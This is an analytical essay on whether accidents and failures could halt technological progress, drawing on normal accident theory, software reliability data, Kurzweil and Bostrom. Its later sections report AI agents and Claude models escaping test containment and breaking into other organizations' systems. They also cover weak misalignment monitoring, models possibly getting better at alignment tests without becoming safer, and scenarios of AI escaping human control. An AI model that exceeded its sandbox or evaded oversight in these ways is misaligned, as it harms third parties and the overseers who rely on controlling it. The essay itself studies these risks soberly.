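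A fairer test needs an organization that is complex, tightly coupled and strongly motivated to avoid accidents. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, chose the US nuclear weapons system. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he collected accidents and near misses from its history and asked whether normal accident theory or high-reliability theory explained each one better. *Accidents, Normal* reports that high-reliability theory did worse. Sagan found that the organizations often failed to learn from accidents, or drew lessons that made matters worse, because each had its own interests to protect. Perrow, who wrote *Accidents, Normal*, was not a neutral judge, since he developed normal accident theory. The evidence is also ambiguous, because none of the incidents led to a nuclear war. In each near miss several defences failed, but at least one held.

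### Whether the theory can be proved wrong

The same ambiguity affects Perrow's theory as a whole. If accidents are inevitable but may be very rare, no period without one can refute the theory. If 400 plants each have a one in 10,000 chance of a normal accident in any year, there will be one every 25 years on average, and the chance of at least one in a century is 98%. If the chance per plant is one in a million, the average gap is 2,500 years and the chance in a century is about 4%. An accident is inevitable in both cases, given enough time, but most people would worry only about the first.

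The classification of accidents causes more trouble. Perrow wrote that the best-known disasters of the 1980s, including Bhopal, Chernobyl, the space shuttle Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill, were not true system accidents, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes. He was candid in not claiming every disaster as support. But if investigators can nearly always find an avoidable mistake, as they did at Three Mile Island, there may be almost no true system accidents. A defender of the theory can likewise explain a good safety record by saying that the system must have been loosely coupled after all.

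In 1981 Perrow counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants and expected about sixteen more within five years. "Near accident" is too vague a category to check that forecast conclusively, but Three Mile Island remains the most serious accident at a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. A better test is to score systems for complexity and coupling first and then compare their accident rates. Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker tried this with the petroleum industry in 1999, and Perrow reported that the results supported his theory. Such a study could have contradicted him, so the theory's claim about which systems have more accidents is testable, but its claim that some accidents are unavoidable is much harder to test.

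### Inevitable accidents and the long-run trend

Progress could continue even if Perrow is entirely right. His theory concerns whether accidents happen, but a halt also depends on how often they happen, how much they destroy and whether people can rebuild. If each accident permanently wiped out a tenth of output per person, accidents would have to happen about once every five years to cancel growth of 2% a year. The gas leak at Bhopal in 1984 killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, but it came nowhere near wiping out a tenth of the world's output per person.

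Perrow himself argued that very large accidents are hard to produce. He noted in *Accidents, Normal* that hundreds of chemical plants had the potential for a disaster like Bhopal, but only one had occurred. The US government counted 17 releases in 20 years that could have been as bad, but each lacked some other condition for disaster, such as an unfavourable wind or a crowded neighbourhood nearby. The chemical plant at Flixborough in England exploded on a Saturday in 1974, when few workers were on site and most of the townspeople were away shopping.

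Perrow also limited the theory to single systems. Before 2000, many people feared that programs that stored years as two digits would fail together and bring down everything connected to them. Some failed, but the failures stayed isolated, and Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. Shared software may have tightened the coupling since. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) cites a badly formatted update to one security product that stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets. This was the kind of failure that Perrow had been relieved not to see in 2000, but people got the computers working again by rebooting them.

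In his practical advice, Perrow assumes that technology as a whole will continue. In the 1984 book he sorted technologies into three groups. He would have abandoned nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restricted marine transport and genetic engineering, and tolerated chemical plants and aviation while improving them. He thought the United States could give up nuclear power because it supplied about 12% of the country's electricity, while other power stations had more than twice that much capacity idle outside peak hours. American nuclear construction did decline, but the decline of one technology is not a halt to technological progress. By 2001 Perrow had noticed that almost all the systems that started in the dangerous corner of his grid had become more linear or more loosely coupled. He still expected trouble because companies kept building new risky systems, and larger ones, near more people.

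### Applying the theory to AI developers

Several papers from 2026 apply this work to the companies that build advanced AI. They most often use the idea of the normalization of deviance, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed while studying the Challenger disaster. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle came back safely, managers became more willing to accept the erosion. On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers argued that the seals might fail in the cold, but their superiors overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven astronauts died. The normalization of deviance requires schedule pressure and a known hazard, unlike a normal accident in Perrow's purest sense.

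Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that the same process is under way at AI companies. They describe four mechanisms:

- Competition puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to delay a release.
- Developers treat earlier releases that went well as evidence that the next one is safe.
- Safety researchers' findings do not reach the people who make the decisions, because the two groups work separately.
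- Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies, so independent oversight is weak.

Barkett and colleagues cite as evidence public resignations by safety researchers and an incident in July 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of containment and compromised other organizations' systems. The incident does not show that the company had gradually come to accept such risks, and Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof" and that the same facts could describe organizations learning under difficult conditions. Their three historical cases (Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes) all ended in disaster. Perrow had complained that accident investigators look only at such cases and never examine the plants that had the same conditions but no accident.

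Not everyone accepts that such accidents are unavoidable. Kroll and colleagues review disasters in which incentives, haste or a dislike of bad news kept people from acting on hazards they knew about, and reject the idea that disasters are freak events arising from unforeseeable interactions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly draws on a safety engineering tradition which holds that organizations can often anticipate and avoid catastrophic accidents if they learn from near misses. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that anyone who applies Perrow's theory to a particular use of AI must describe the interactions involved, not just observe that AI is complicated.

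*Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) comes closer to doing this. It collects 150 incidents from working systems with at least two interacting AI components, and sorts them into 23 kinds of failure according to the boundary between components where each incident began. The incidents are evidence that failures at these boundaries reach users. They cannot show that interacting systems fail more often than simple ones, because the paper includes no simple systems and does not count the times when nothing went wrong.

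The most direct evidence about the companies themselves comes from their published safety policies, which state what tests and precautions they will apply to dangerous models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that xAI had changed "would" to "may" in several of its commitments. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared twelve pairs of successive policies from seven developers. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. When developers published accounts of their revisions, those accounts did not specifically identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

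These figures offer more than an analogy, but they have limits. The 75% excludes 173 new commitments. With those included, weakenings make up just under half of all changes. Language models did the first round of coding and all the independent checks, while Zhu settled the disputed cases. The pattern only partly fits Vaughan's account. If information were just getting lost between departments, developers would overlook strengthenings as often as weakenings. Zhu thinks the difference better fits an older idea in sociology, that organizations display their rules to outsiders but act differently in practice, though the study does not establish motives.

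Barkett and colleagues propose using the timing of developers' revisions to tell learning from normalization. Revisions should follow new information about safety if developers are learning, or moves by competitors if they are drifting. Zhu measured the direction of the changes and how openly developers announced them, but did not compare their timing with either kind of event.

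## The view that failures are permanent but not decisive

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil began his answer to critics by conceding that "imperfection is an inherent feature of any complex process", including human intelligence. Perrow would have accepted this point. Kurzweil expected failures to continue for as long as people build complicated things, but he didn't expect them to do enough damage to stop technological progress.

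### Kurzweil's argument step by step

Kurzweil never set out his reasoning formally, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Every complex process is imperfect, so failures will never stop.
2. People can nonetheless make critical systems reliable enough to use.
3. The failures that remain do limited damage, and people repair it.
4. Therefore the trend continues.

Kurzweil's evidence that critical systems are reliable was the software that lands aircraft and monitors patients in intensive care, which he said "almost never" malfunctions. In his 2001 reply to Lanier, he had added that he knew of no crash caused by automatic landing software, and that nobody could say the same of human pilots. Where failure rates were alarming, he thought human error was more often to blame. This last point does little for his case, because progress could also be halted by human error. Besides, as Littlewood and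 Strigini (2000) observe in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, software has no parts that wear out, so all its failures come from mistakes people make in designing it.

Kurzweil supported the claim that people repair failures with one example, the Pentium, an Intel processor that Ray had cited. Some early Pentiums gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions. Kurzweil replied that the problems with Intel's chips were extremely subtle, had almost no repercussions and were soon fixed. But he did not discuss the space shuttles and interplanetary probes that Ray had also cited, which nobody can repair after they are lost.

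He also appealed to self-organizing methods, such as neural networks, as he had in his reply to Lanier. A system that learns needs less hand-written code, so it avoids the faults that code would have contained. This shows that the number of lines of code is a poor guide to how often a system will fail, but not that learned systems fail less often than written ones.

### Wood's answer on buggy software and human-level AI

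In *AI, buggy software, and the Singularity* (2010), David Wood, who writes about future technology, gave two answers to the narrower objection that nobody could build a machine as intelligent as a person because all software has bugs.

Wood argued that quality depends on what users demand. People put up with crashes on a desktop computer, so manufacturers release programs with known bugs. Makers of critical software must meet a higher standard, which is harder but possible. Wood also described an experimental operating system from Microsoft Research, coincidentally named Singularity, that isolated every program and device driver. None could alter another's memory, so a fault in one was less likely to crash the rest.

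His other answer was that a defective system can still be intelligent. The human brain has many defects and works better after a night's sleep, and designers can make AI tolerate faults too. Language models are later evidence for this, since they make frequent mistakes and still do skilled work.

A reader, Paul Beardow, replied that containing an error does not eliminate it. A damaged AI might keep running and produce wrong answers, and Beardow wondered whether people would trust it or think of it as mentally ill. This objection does not refute Wood, who argued only that bugs do not make human-level AI impossible. But it is a problem for Kurzweil's third step, because people can repair only the failures they notice, and a plausible wrong answer is much harder to notice than a crash.

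### How software works with so many faults in it

The best-known evidence on how faults relate to failures comes from Edward Adams's 1984 study of IBM software. Adams wanted to know whether customers should install fixes for faults that had not yet caused them trouble. He traced failure reports for nine widely used products and estimated how often a typical user would run into each fault. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, averaged his results across the nine products.

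| How often one user would meet the fault | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| Once in 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| Once in 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| Once in 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| Once in 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| Once in 16 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| Once in 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| Once in 1.6 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The right-hand column is each group's share of faults divided by the number of years between its failures, scaled so that the column adds up to 100%. Faults in the top row are more than 80 times as common as those in the bottom row, but the bottom row causes nearly 40 times as many failures. The two groups that cause failures least often make up 61.6% of the faults and account for 2.9% of the failures, while the two that cause them most often make up 1.4% of the faults and account for 53.7% of the failures.

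The rarest kind of fault appears about once in 5,000 years of use, a rate that can be measured only by combining the use of many computers. If 10,000 customers each run a program for a year, they accumulate 10,000 years of use, and such a fault will turn up about twice. Each customer can reasonably regard it as nonexistent, although the manufacturer keeps hearing about it. On 100 million computers, the same fault would cause about 55 failures a day. These failures would still be local, provided they struck different machines at different times.

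Adams's figures show how widely fault counts and failure counts can differ, but they are old and come from one company. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls the data set tiny but notes that it is one of the few public ones to include how much people used the software. IBM had this information because it charged customers by machine usage.

Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, offer a mathematical explanation for the pattern. If each test has a probability E of triggering a particular fault, the chance that the fault survives t tests is e^(−Et). Testers soon find the faults with a high E and may never find those with a low one. In a large program with many kinds of fault, the chance that the next test fails works out at roughly

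k/t,

where k is a constant that depends on the quality of the program at the start and on how widely the tests range. Ten times as much testing therefore makes the program ten times as reliable, but removes only about 2.3k faults. Suppose that k is 50 and that 500 faults remain after 10,000 tests. One test in 200 now fails. After 100,000 tests only one in 2,000 fails, yet about 385 of the 500 faults are still there.

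Brady and colleagues call their result a version of Murphy's law. Testing removes the fewest faults that will let the program pass its tests. The rest remain latent, and a change in how people use the program may trigger them. In Brady and colleagues' experience, a second tester often finds several important bugs quite quickly in a thoroughly "tested" program.

Cobb and Mills called it a myth that software failures are unavoidable, and recommended that programmers prove each part of a program correct before anyone runs it. They reported that the software in an IBM typewriter, 63,000 lines written partly in this way, had served millions of users for more than six years without a reported failure. Cobb and Mills worked for a company that promoted the method, and a program with no reported failures may still contain faults. If they were right, though, Kurzweil conceded more than he needed to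 in the first step of his argument.

### Measured reliability and the Boeing 737 MAX

Kurzweil gave no figures for the reliability of critical software, but some exist. Littlewood and Strigini cite an analysis of US aviation records that tentatively put the failure rate of some aircraft software at between one in 10 million and one in 100 million hours. The lower rate means one failure in about 11,000 years of continuous operation. A type of AT&T telephone switch was out of service for less than two hours in 40 years, from all causes. These figures come from industries that were already careful about reliability before they had computers. Littlewood and Strigini found hardly any comparable figures for ordinary commercial software.

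The requirement for airliners is stricter still. Flight controls should not be expected to fail catastrophically even once in the working life of all the aircraft of one type, which engineers usually translate as one failure in a billion hours. The Boeing 737 MAX fell far short of this. According to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026), two crashes, off Indonesia in 2018 and in Ethiopia in 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software acted on false sensor readings and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

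The crashes refute Kurzweil's broader claim that sophisticated systems in critical roles almost never malfunction, but not his narrower one, because this software did not land the aircraft. He could reply that two crashes are very few among all airline flights, but the same malfunction destroyed two aircraft of one new type within five months, so aviation's low average crash rate did not protect the people flying on that type.

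Aviation still continued. On October 20, 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the largest version of the aircraft, the MAX 10, for passenger service. More than 30 customers had ordered 1,555 of them. Boeing (2026) lists among the new safety features an improved system for measuring the angle at which the wing meets the air, the quantity the sensors had misreported. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* that the approval also triggers new safety requirements for the rest of the MAX fleet. This is close to what Kurzweil's third step predicts. People found the fault, changed the design and kept flying, and airlines that did not want to wait for Boeing could buy a competing aircraft from Airbus.

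However, the repair was slow and incomplete, because Boeing had corrected a design fault without fixing the organization behind it. Boeing once expected to deliver the first MAX 10 in 2023 and now expects to deliver it in 2027, though OPB attributes the delays to technical and regulatory problems in general. In 2024 a panel flew off a MAX 9 in mid-air, which raised new doubts about how Boeing built its aircraft. The FAA did not trust Boeing to certify newly built 737 MAX and 787 jets itself again until July 2026, after an eight-month review of the company's production and quality systems, as Walsh reported in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (2026).

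### How well people repair what fails

Engineers in other fields have a good record of learning from failure. Hatton (2001), in *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure*, recalls that as many as one in four iron railway bridges fell down in the 1850s, until engineers discovered why. In 1879 a strong gale blew down the Tay Bridge in Scotland, killing 75 people on a train. Largely because of the public outcry, engineers made the nearby Forth Bridge far stronger than it needed to be. Bridges now almost never fail twice in the same way.

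Hatton argued that software was the exception. Programmers kept repeating mistakes that their profession had known about for ten or twenty years. The committees that define programming languages made this worse, because they were reluctant to remove troublesome features that old programs depended on. The main obstacle was tracing failures to the faults that caused them. Hatton and a colleague once spent three months, on and off, tracing a discrepancy between two computers to a single line in a program of more than 70,000.

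Hatton's most striking example is an Airbus A320 flight in August 1988. The cockpit display showed a rapid series of faults in the landing gear, flight computers and hydraulics, then warned of smoke in the lavatory, although there was no fire. The landing gear really was faulty, and the pilots had to fly low past the control tower three times so controllers could inspect it. At least one similar incident followed in November, and engineers needed another nine months to produce a fix.

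Repairs can also introduce new faults. Hatton, citing Adams's study, says about one fix in seven is faulty. If each faulty fix adds one new fault, programmers need about 700 fixes to clear 600 faults, which is a nuisance but doesn't threaten progress. Debugging would become hopeless only if each fix created, on average, at least one new fault. Cobb and Mills read Adams more pessimistically and say that most of the failures he traced came from earlier attempts to fix something else. Both accounts could be true, because a new fault in a heavily used part of a program can cause more failures than hundreds of old ones in rarely used parts.

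Wood expected AI to make repair much faster. Replying to a reader in 2010, Wood suggested that an AI that fixed one of its own bugs would become better at finding the next, harder one, and might improve enormously in an afternoon. The arithmetic of faulty fixes applies to such a system too, and the system has to diagnose itself while it still has faults.

### A simple model of growth and loss

Even if people repair most failures, Kurzweil's conclusion doesn't follow unless the gains from progress exceed the losses. A simple model, with invented figures for losses, illustrates what this requires.

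Let capability grow continuously at a rate g. Failures arrive at an average rate of λ per year, and each destroys a fraction d of whatever capability exists at the time. Over t years there are about λt failures, and each one multiplies capability by 1 − d. Starting from C₀, capability becomes

C(t) = C₀ · e^(gt) · (1 − d)^(λt).

Taking logarithms and dividing the growth by t gives the net growth rate:

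g + λ ln(1 − d).

The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so the second term is the drag from failures. Suppose g is 2% a year and a failure destroys a tenth of capability once every 20 years. Since ln 0.9 is about −0.105, the drag is 0.105 / 20, or roughly 0.5% a year, and net growth is about 1.5%. After a century, capability is 4.4 times its starting level instead of 7.4 times, so people are much poorer than they could have been, but the trend continues.

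For growth to stop, losses of 10% would have to happen about every five years, or losses of 1% every six months, because that is how long growth takes to make up each loss. Faster growth is harder to stop. If computing per dollar rises 49% a year, losses of 10% would have to happen about every three months.

Lanier and Ray could object that the model treats λ as fixed, when they argued that failures multiply as systems grow. The model can accommodate this. If failures start at one every 20 years and become more frequent in direct proportion to capability, growth slows steadily. It stops when capability reaches about 3.8 times its starting level, because by then failures destroy a tenth of it every five years or so. Kurzweil therefore needs failure rates to be low today, and he also needs either failures not to become more frequent and severe this fast as capability grows, or engineers to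 keep finding ways to offset the increase. The good record of landing software in 2001 is evidence about the level of λ at that time, but little evidence about whether λ was rising or falling.

### Repair and past survival as assumptions

Another assumption of the model is that people can always rebuild. After each failure, growth resumes at the old rate, as if the engineers, factories and knowledge needed for recovery had survived. Most real failures are like this, because they damage one system while others keep working. But the ability to recover can decline even as reliability improves. Littlewood and Strigini describe how air traffic controllers could traditionally take over by hand if their software failed, which was one reason for not treating the software as critical to safety. As traffic grows, controllers become less able to manage it without the software. A failure that destroyed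 all means of recovery would make d equal to 1. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no rate of growth could compensate for even one such failure.

Kurzweil also inferred the future from past survival, which is weaker evidence than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that testers must run a safety system about 4,600 times without a failure to be 99% confident that it fails no more than once in 1,000 uses, and about 46,000 times for once in 10,000. The same reasoning applies to technology as a whole. If it has gone 250 years without a decisive failure, a risk above 1.2% a year is unlikely, because even at 1.2% the chance of getting through those years would have been only 5%. But a risk of 1.2% a year would still mean a 70% chance of at least one decisive failure in the next century. The record is also consistent with a risk of one in 1,000 a year, or one in a million, and we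 can't determine which is right from the record alone.

Defenders of Kurzweil can cite not just survival but also the many smaller failures from which people recovered. That record is good evidence about future failures of a similar kind. It is weaker evidence if conditions change because, as Brady and colleagues explained, long use removes the faults that familiar conditions trigger and leaves the others.

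In the mailing-list discussion Jones took part in, Peter Ladkin gave the example of older Unix computers that count time in 32 bits. Their clocks will run out of numbers in 2038, and decades of good service are no evidence of how they will behave then. Engineers know about this fault and can test for it by setting the clock forward, but Ladkin knew of no general method for finding dependencies that nobody has thought of. The British nuclear industry deals with the problem by treating any modified program as a new one, whose reliability must be shown from the beginning. By that standard, technology as a whole has hardly any track record, because people keep modifying it.

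## The view that one large failure could be enough

Kurzweil's case depends on a long record of failures from which people recovered. Someone who thinks a single failure could halt progress can accept that record, because a failure that ended civilization would have left nobody to record it. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) classify disasters by whether people can recover from them. A catastrophe may affect a tenth of humanity and still allow recovery, as when Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed a third of its people. An existential catastrophe permanently prevents humanity from reaching its potential, so people could not use what they learned from it to try again.

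### Why averages mislead when a failure is final

Let p be the chance, in any one year, of a failure that nobody can undo. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − p. If p stays the same, the chance of getting through n years is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of an unrecoverable failure | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
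| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |

Average growth hides the risk of one large failure. Suppose capability grows 2% a year, with a 1% chance each year of an event that permanently destroys all of it. Averaged over all possible futures, capability still grows by almost 1% a year and reaches 2.65 times its starting level after a century. But in 63% of those futures capability is zero by then, and in the other 37% it is 7.2 times its starting level. If small failures instead destroyed 1% of capability every year, the average would be the same, but every future would end at 2.65 times the starting level.

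The annual risk could rise or fall over time. If it starts at 1% and halves every 20 years, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 75%. If it starts at only 0.1% but doubles every 20 years, the chance of surviving even one century is about 41%. Long-run survival therefore depends on whether people reduce the risk faster than new technology adds to it.

We cannot determine p from past survival, so the argument must depend on how such a failure might happen. It could be a disaster too destructive to recover from, AI that escapes human control, or an accident so frightening that societies give up the technology involved.

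### Nuclear war and the vulnerable world

Vinge's talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* also considered nuclear war, a much worse possibility than a slump in software. He wrote that between 1970 and 1990, tens of thousands of nuclear weapons might have gone off within days, "perhaps without any conscious political trigger". He thought a return to mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first, was very plausible. He thought it could plausibly be a "civilization killer" when combined with environmental stress.

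Vinge was sceptical of the best-known claims about nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. He was more worried that people were applying so much ingenuity to their own destruction, more than with any other threat he could think of, and that military planners kept raising the level of damage they considered acceptable.

He thought civilization was more likely to go through a cycle of disastrous collapses and recoveries than to enter a peaceful golden age, and he did not conclude that a nuclear war would end technology for good. He admitted that almost nothing is known about how severe these collapses would be or how long they would last, except that the worst could probably kill everyone on Earth. Historians can study how well societies recovered from past collapses, but none of those collapses followed a nuclear war.

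Vinge's remedy was to build self-sufficient settlements away from Earth. If Earth and one such settlement each had an independent 1% chance of being lost each year, the chance of losing both within a century would be about 40%, compared with 63% for Earth alone. The settlement would not provide this benefit if the same war reached both.

Nuclear weapons are one example of a more general danger that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, described in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

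The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, it is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He means today's world, in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from secretly preparing crimes, countries cannot reliably solve shared problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

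Bostrom describes four ways in which a technology could be a black ball.

- It could put mass destruction within reach of individuals or small groups. In his main example, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery.
- It could give powerful states a strong incentive to use destructive weapons, for instance by making it safe to strike first.
- It could tempt a great many people to do slight damage that adds up to devastation, as in a much worse version of global warming.
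- It could carry a hidden risk, so that people cause the disaster by accident while doing something they reasonably believe is worthwhile.

Only the hidden risk is clearly a case of technology failing. In the other cases the weapon or machine may work perfectly, so better engineering would not help. The nearest historical example of a hidden risk is the American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954. Scientists expected a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but it was 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction. In 1942, physicists had correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the yield calculation rather than the one about the atmosphere.

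The example of easy nuclear weapons shows how a halt could last. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city and could not be deterred, there would be about 8,000 such people today. Governments might try to confiscate the glass and batteries needed to make the bombs. If they failed, society could disintegrate until nobody could assemble a bomb. Survivors who rebuilt would face the same danger as soon as they could make sheet glass and generate electricity again. Technology might then rise and fall repeatedly without ever getting far past that level, which would be a full halt because no recovery would last.

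Most devastation in Bostrom's sense would be less final. He sets the threshold at the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Ordinary growth could make up the economic loss within a few decades. The hypothesis could therefore be true, and billions of people could suffer, without the long-run trend ending.

### Objections to the hypothesis

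The hypothesis also does not specify the level of technology at which the danger appears, or the probability that people will reach it soon. Bostrom regards its truth as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Critics can fairly ask what evidence would count against it, since a harmless invention does not rule out a dangerous one later.

A more substantive objection is that inventions are not independent draws. The science that might let someone design a dangerous virus also produces vaccines and better ways to detect outbreaks, and a richer society can afford more protection. Bostrom partly agrees. He adds strings between the balls to represent inventions that bring others with them, and recommends speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. But he replies that protection may remain much harder than destruction. For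 example, some eighty years after the invention of nuclear weapons, no country has a reliable defence against a large missile attack.

Bostrom's proposed remedy has drawn more criticism than his hypothesis that the world is vulnerable. He argues that a general ability to survive black balls would require intensive policing and strong global governance. His example of such policing is a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear around the neck. A reader who commented on *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay critical of the hypothesis, objected that people often overstate Bostrom's claim. Bostrom holds that mass surveillance would be necessary if, for instance, a single malicious use of some biotechnology could kill billions, and that the case for it is only as strong as the probability that the world is vulnerable.

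Even with that qualification, the solution could itself halt progress. At present, a government that suppresses new technology falls behind rivals that continue to develop it. A world government with complete surveillance would have no rivals, so a decision to forbid change might last for a very long time. Bostrom says almost nothing about such downsides because he considers them already well known.

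### Artificial intelligence that escapes human control

A runaway AI might end human control of the world without ending technological progress. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes three outcomes: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose all meaningful influence over the future. Disempowerment could happen gradually, as people hand over more decisions to AI and lose the ability to take them back. People might survive it and even prosper.

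In that situation the trend could continue or accelerate. More computing power and better machines are useful for almost any goal, so an AI with goals of its own would usually have reason to improve them. Computing per dollar might keep rising for centuries while people had no say in how the computers were used. Output per person would be a poor guide, because it would not show who controlled the output and would be meaningless if there were no people. Whether to call this progress is a question about values, but it would not be a halt, because capability would still be growing.

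An AI could still halt technological progress. It might destroy the power stations and chip factories it needed before it could run them without people. Someone might use it to start a war or a pandemic, with the consequences already described. Or an AI in control might have a goal that required no further invention, and might suppress research that could produce a rival. These possibilities require the AI to be incompetent in one important respect or to have unusual aims, so they are narrower than the general fear of losing control.

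### How large the AI risk is now

As of July 2026, Anthropic, a leading AI developer, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low. A model is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's previous report rated the risk "very low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can hide from tests, and very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all of their behaviour. If a model did have such misalignment, the company considers it "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

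In October, three researchers at METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined this claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess agreed with the claim that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

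The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it asked for no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their agreement matters less than the reason for it. If the risk is low because the models cannot yet cause a catastrophe, p will rise as they become more capable, unless alignment and safeguards improve as well.

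METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) concerns the danger that AI will speed up AI research itself. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Nobody can yet give a well-founded estimate of p for AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) calls the science of this risk "nascent" and points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at the tests.

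The incidents of 2026 show how an ordinary failure can do more harm when it involves a capable system. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers during hacking tests. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but someone had misconfigured the test and the connection was live. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the cases. After finding it, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. A weaker model could not have broken in, so the same configuration fault would have done little harm.

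People draw different lessons from such events. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) presents them as steps towards the catastrophe that Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted in a book a year earlier, as it does the July break-ins by OpenAI agents into other companies' systems. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is less pessimistic. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he judged most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones.

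Sceptics can reply that so far people have discovered the incidents, traced the causes and told those affected, much as Kurzweil would have expected. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI does not automatically gain power as it becomes more capable. They think AI spreads through the economy slowly, and that people can use familiar measures such as restricted access, monitoring and automatic cut-offs to limit what it can do.

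*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also sets a high standard of proof, though it is not a sceptical work. Because populations are widely dispersed and live in very different circumstances, an argument for extinction must explain, with separate evidence for each step, why people would fail to intervene, why none would survive or adapt, and why nothing they preserved would allow a recovery.

This argument is a strong reply to anyone who treats a break-in as proof of coming extinction. It is weaker as a prediction, because the safeguards sceptics rely on have to work against systems more capable than any people have tested them on. A permanent loss of control also takes fewer steps than extinction, because nobody has to die.

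### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

An accident can also stop a technology without destroying much, if it persuades voters, investors or regulators to give the technology up. Nuclear power is the usual example. American utilities ordered no new reactors for decades after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, though the accident may not have been the reason.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island does not explain the collapse in US reactor orders well, because the market for new plants had almost disappeared before it. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only 13 from 1975 through 1978, and they later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7% a year, but growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis. Construction costs and interest rates were also rising.

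The accident still did harm, because new safety rules required builders to change half-finished plants, which caused delays and added interest payments. This makes the effects of the accident hard to separate from those of the weak economics. But utilities completed many of those plants, and the number of working reactors in the United States rose from about 70 in 1979 to 112 in 1990. According to Energy Collective's *The future of nuclear energy in the US and worldwide* (2026), 94 reactors now supply 19% of the country's electricity, a larger share than when Perrow proposed giving them up.

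The worldwide pattern is similar. Reactor construction starts peaked at more than 40 in 1976, ten years before the Chernobyl disaster, and fell to a handful a year in the 1990s. Countries responded differently to the same events. Italy closed its last reactor in 1990, partly because of Chernobyl. France continued the huge building programme it had begun after the oil crisis, and by 1990 it was getting about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power.

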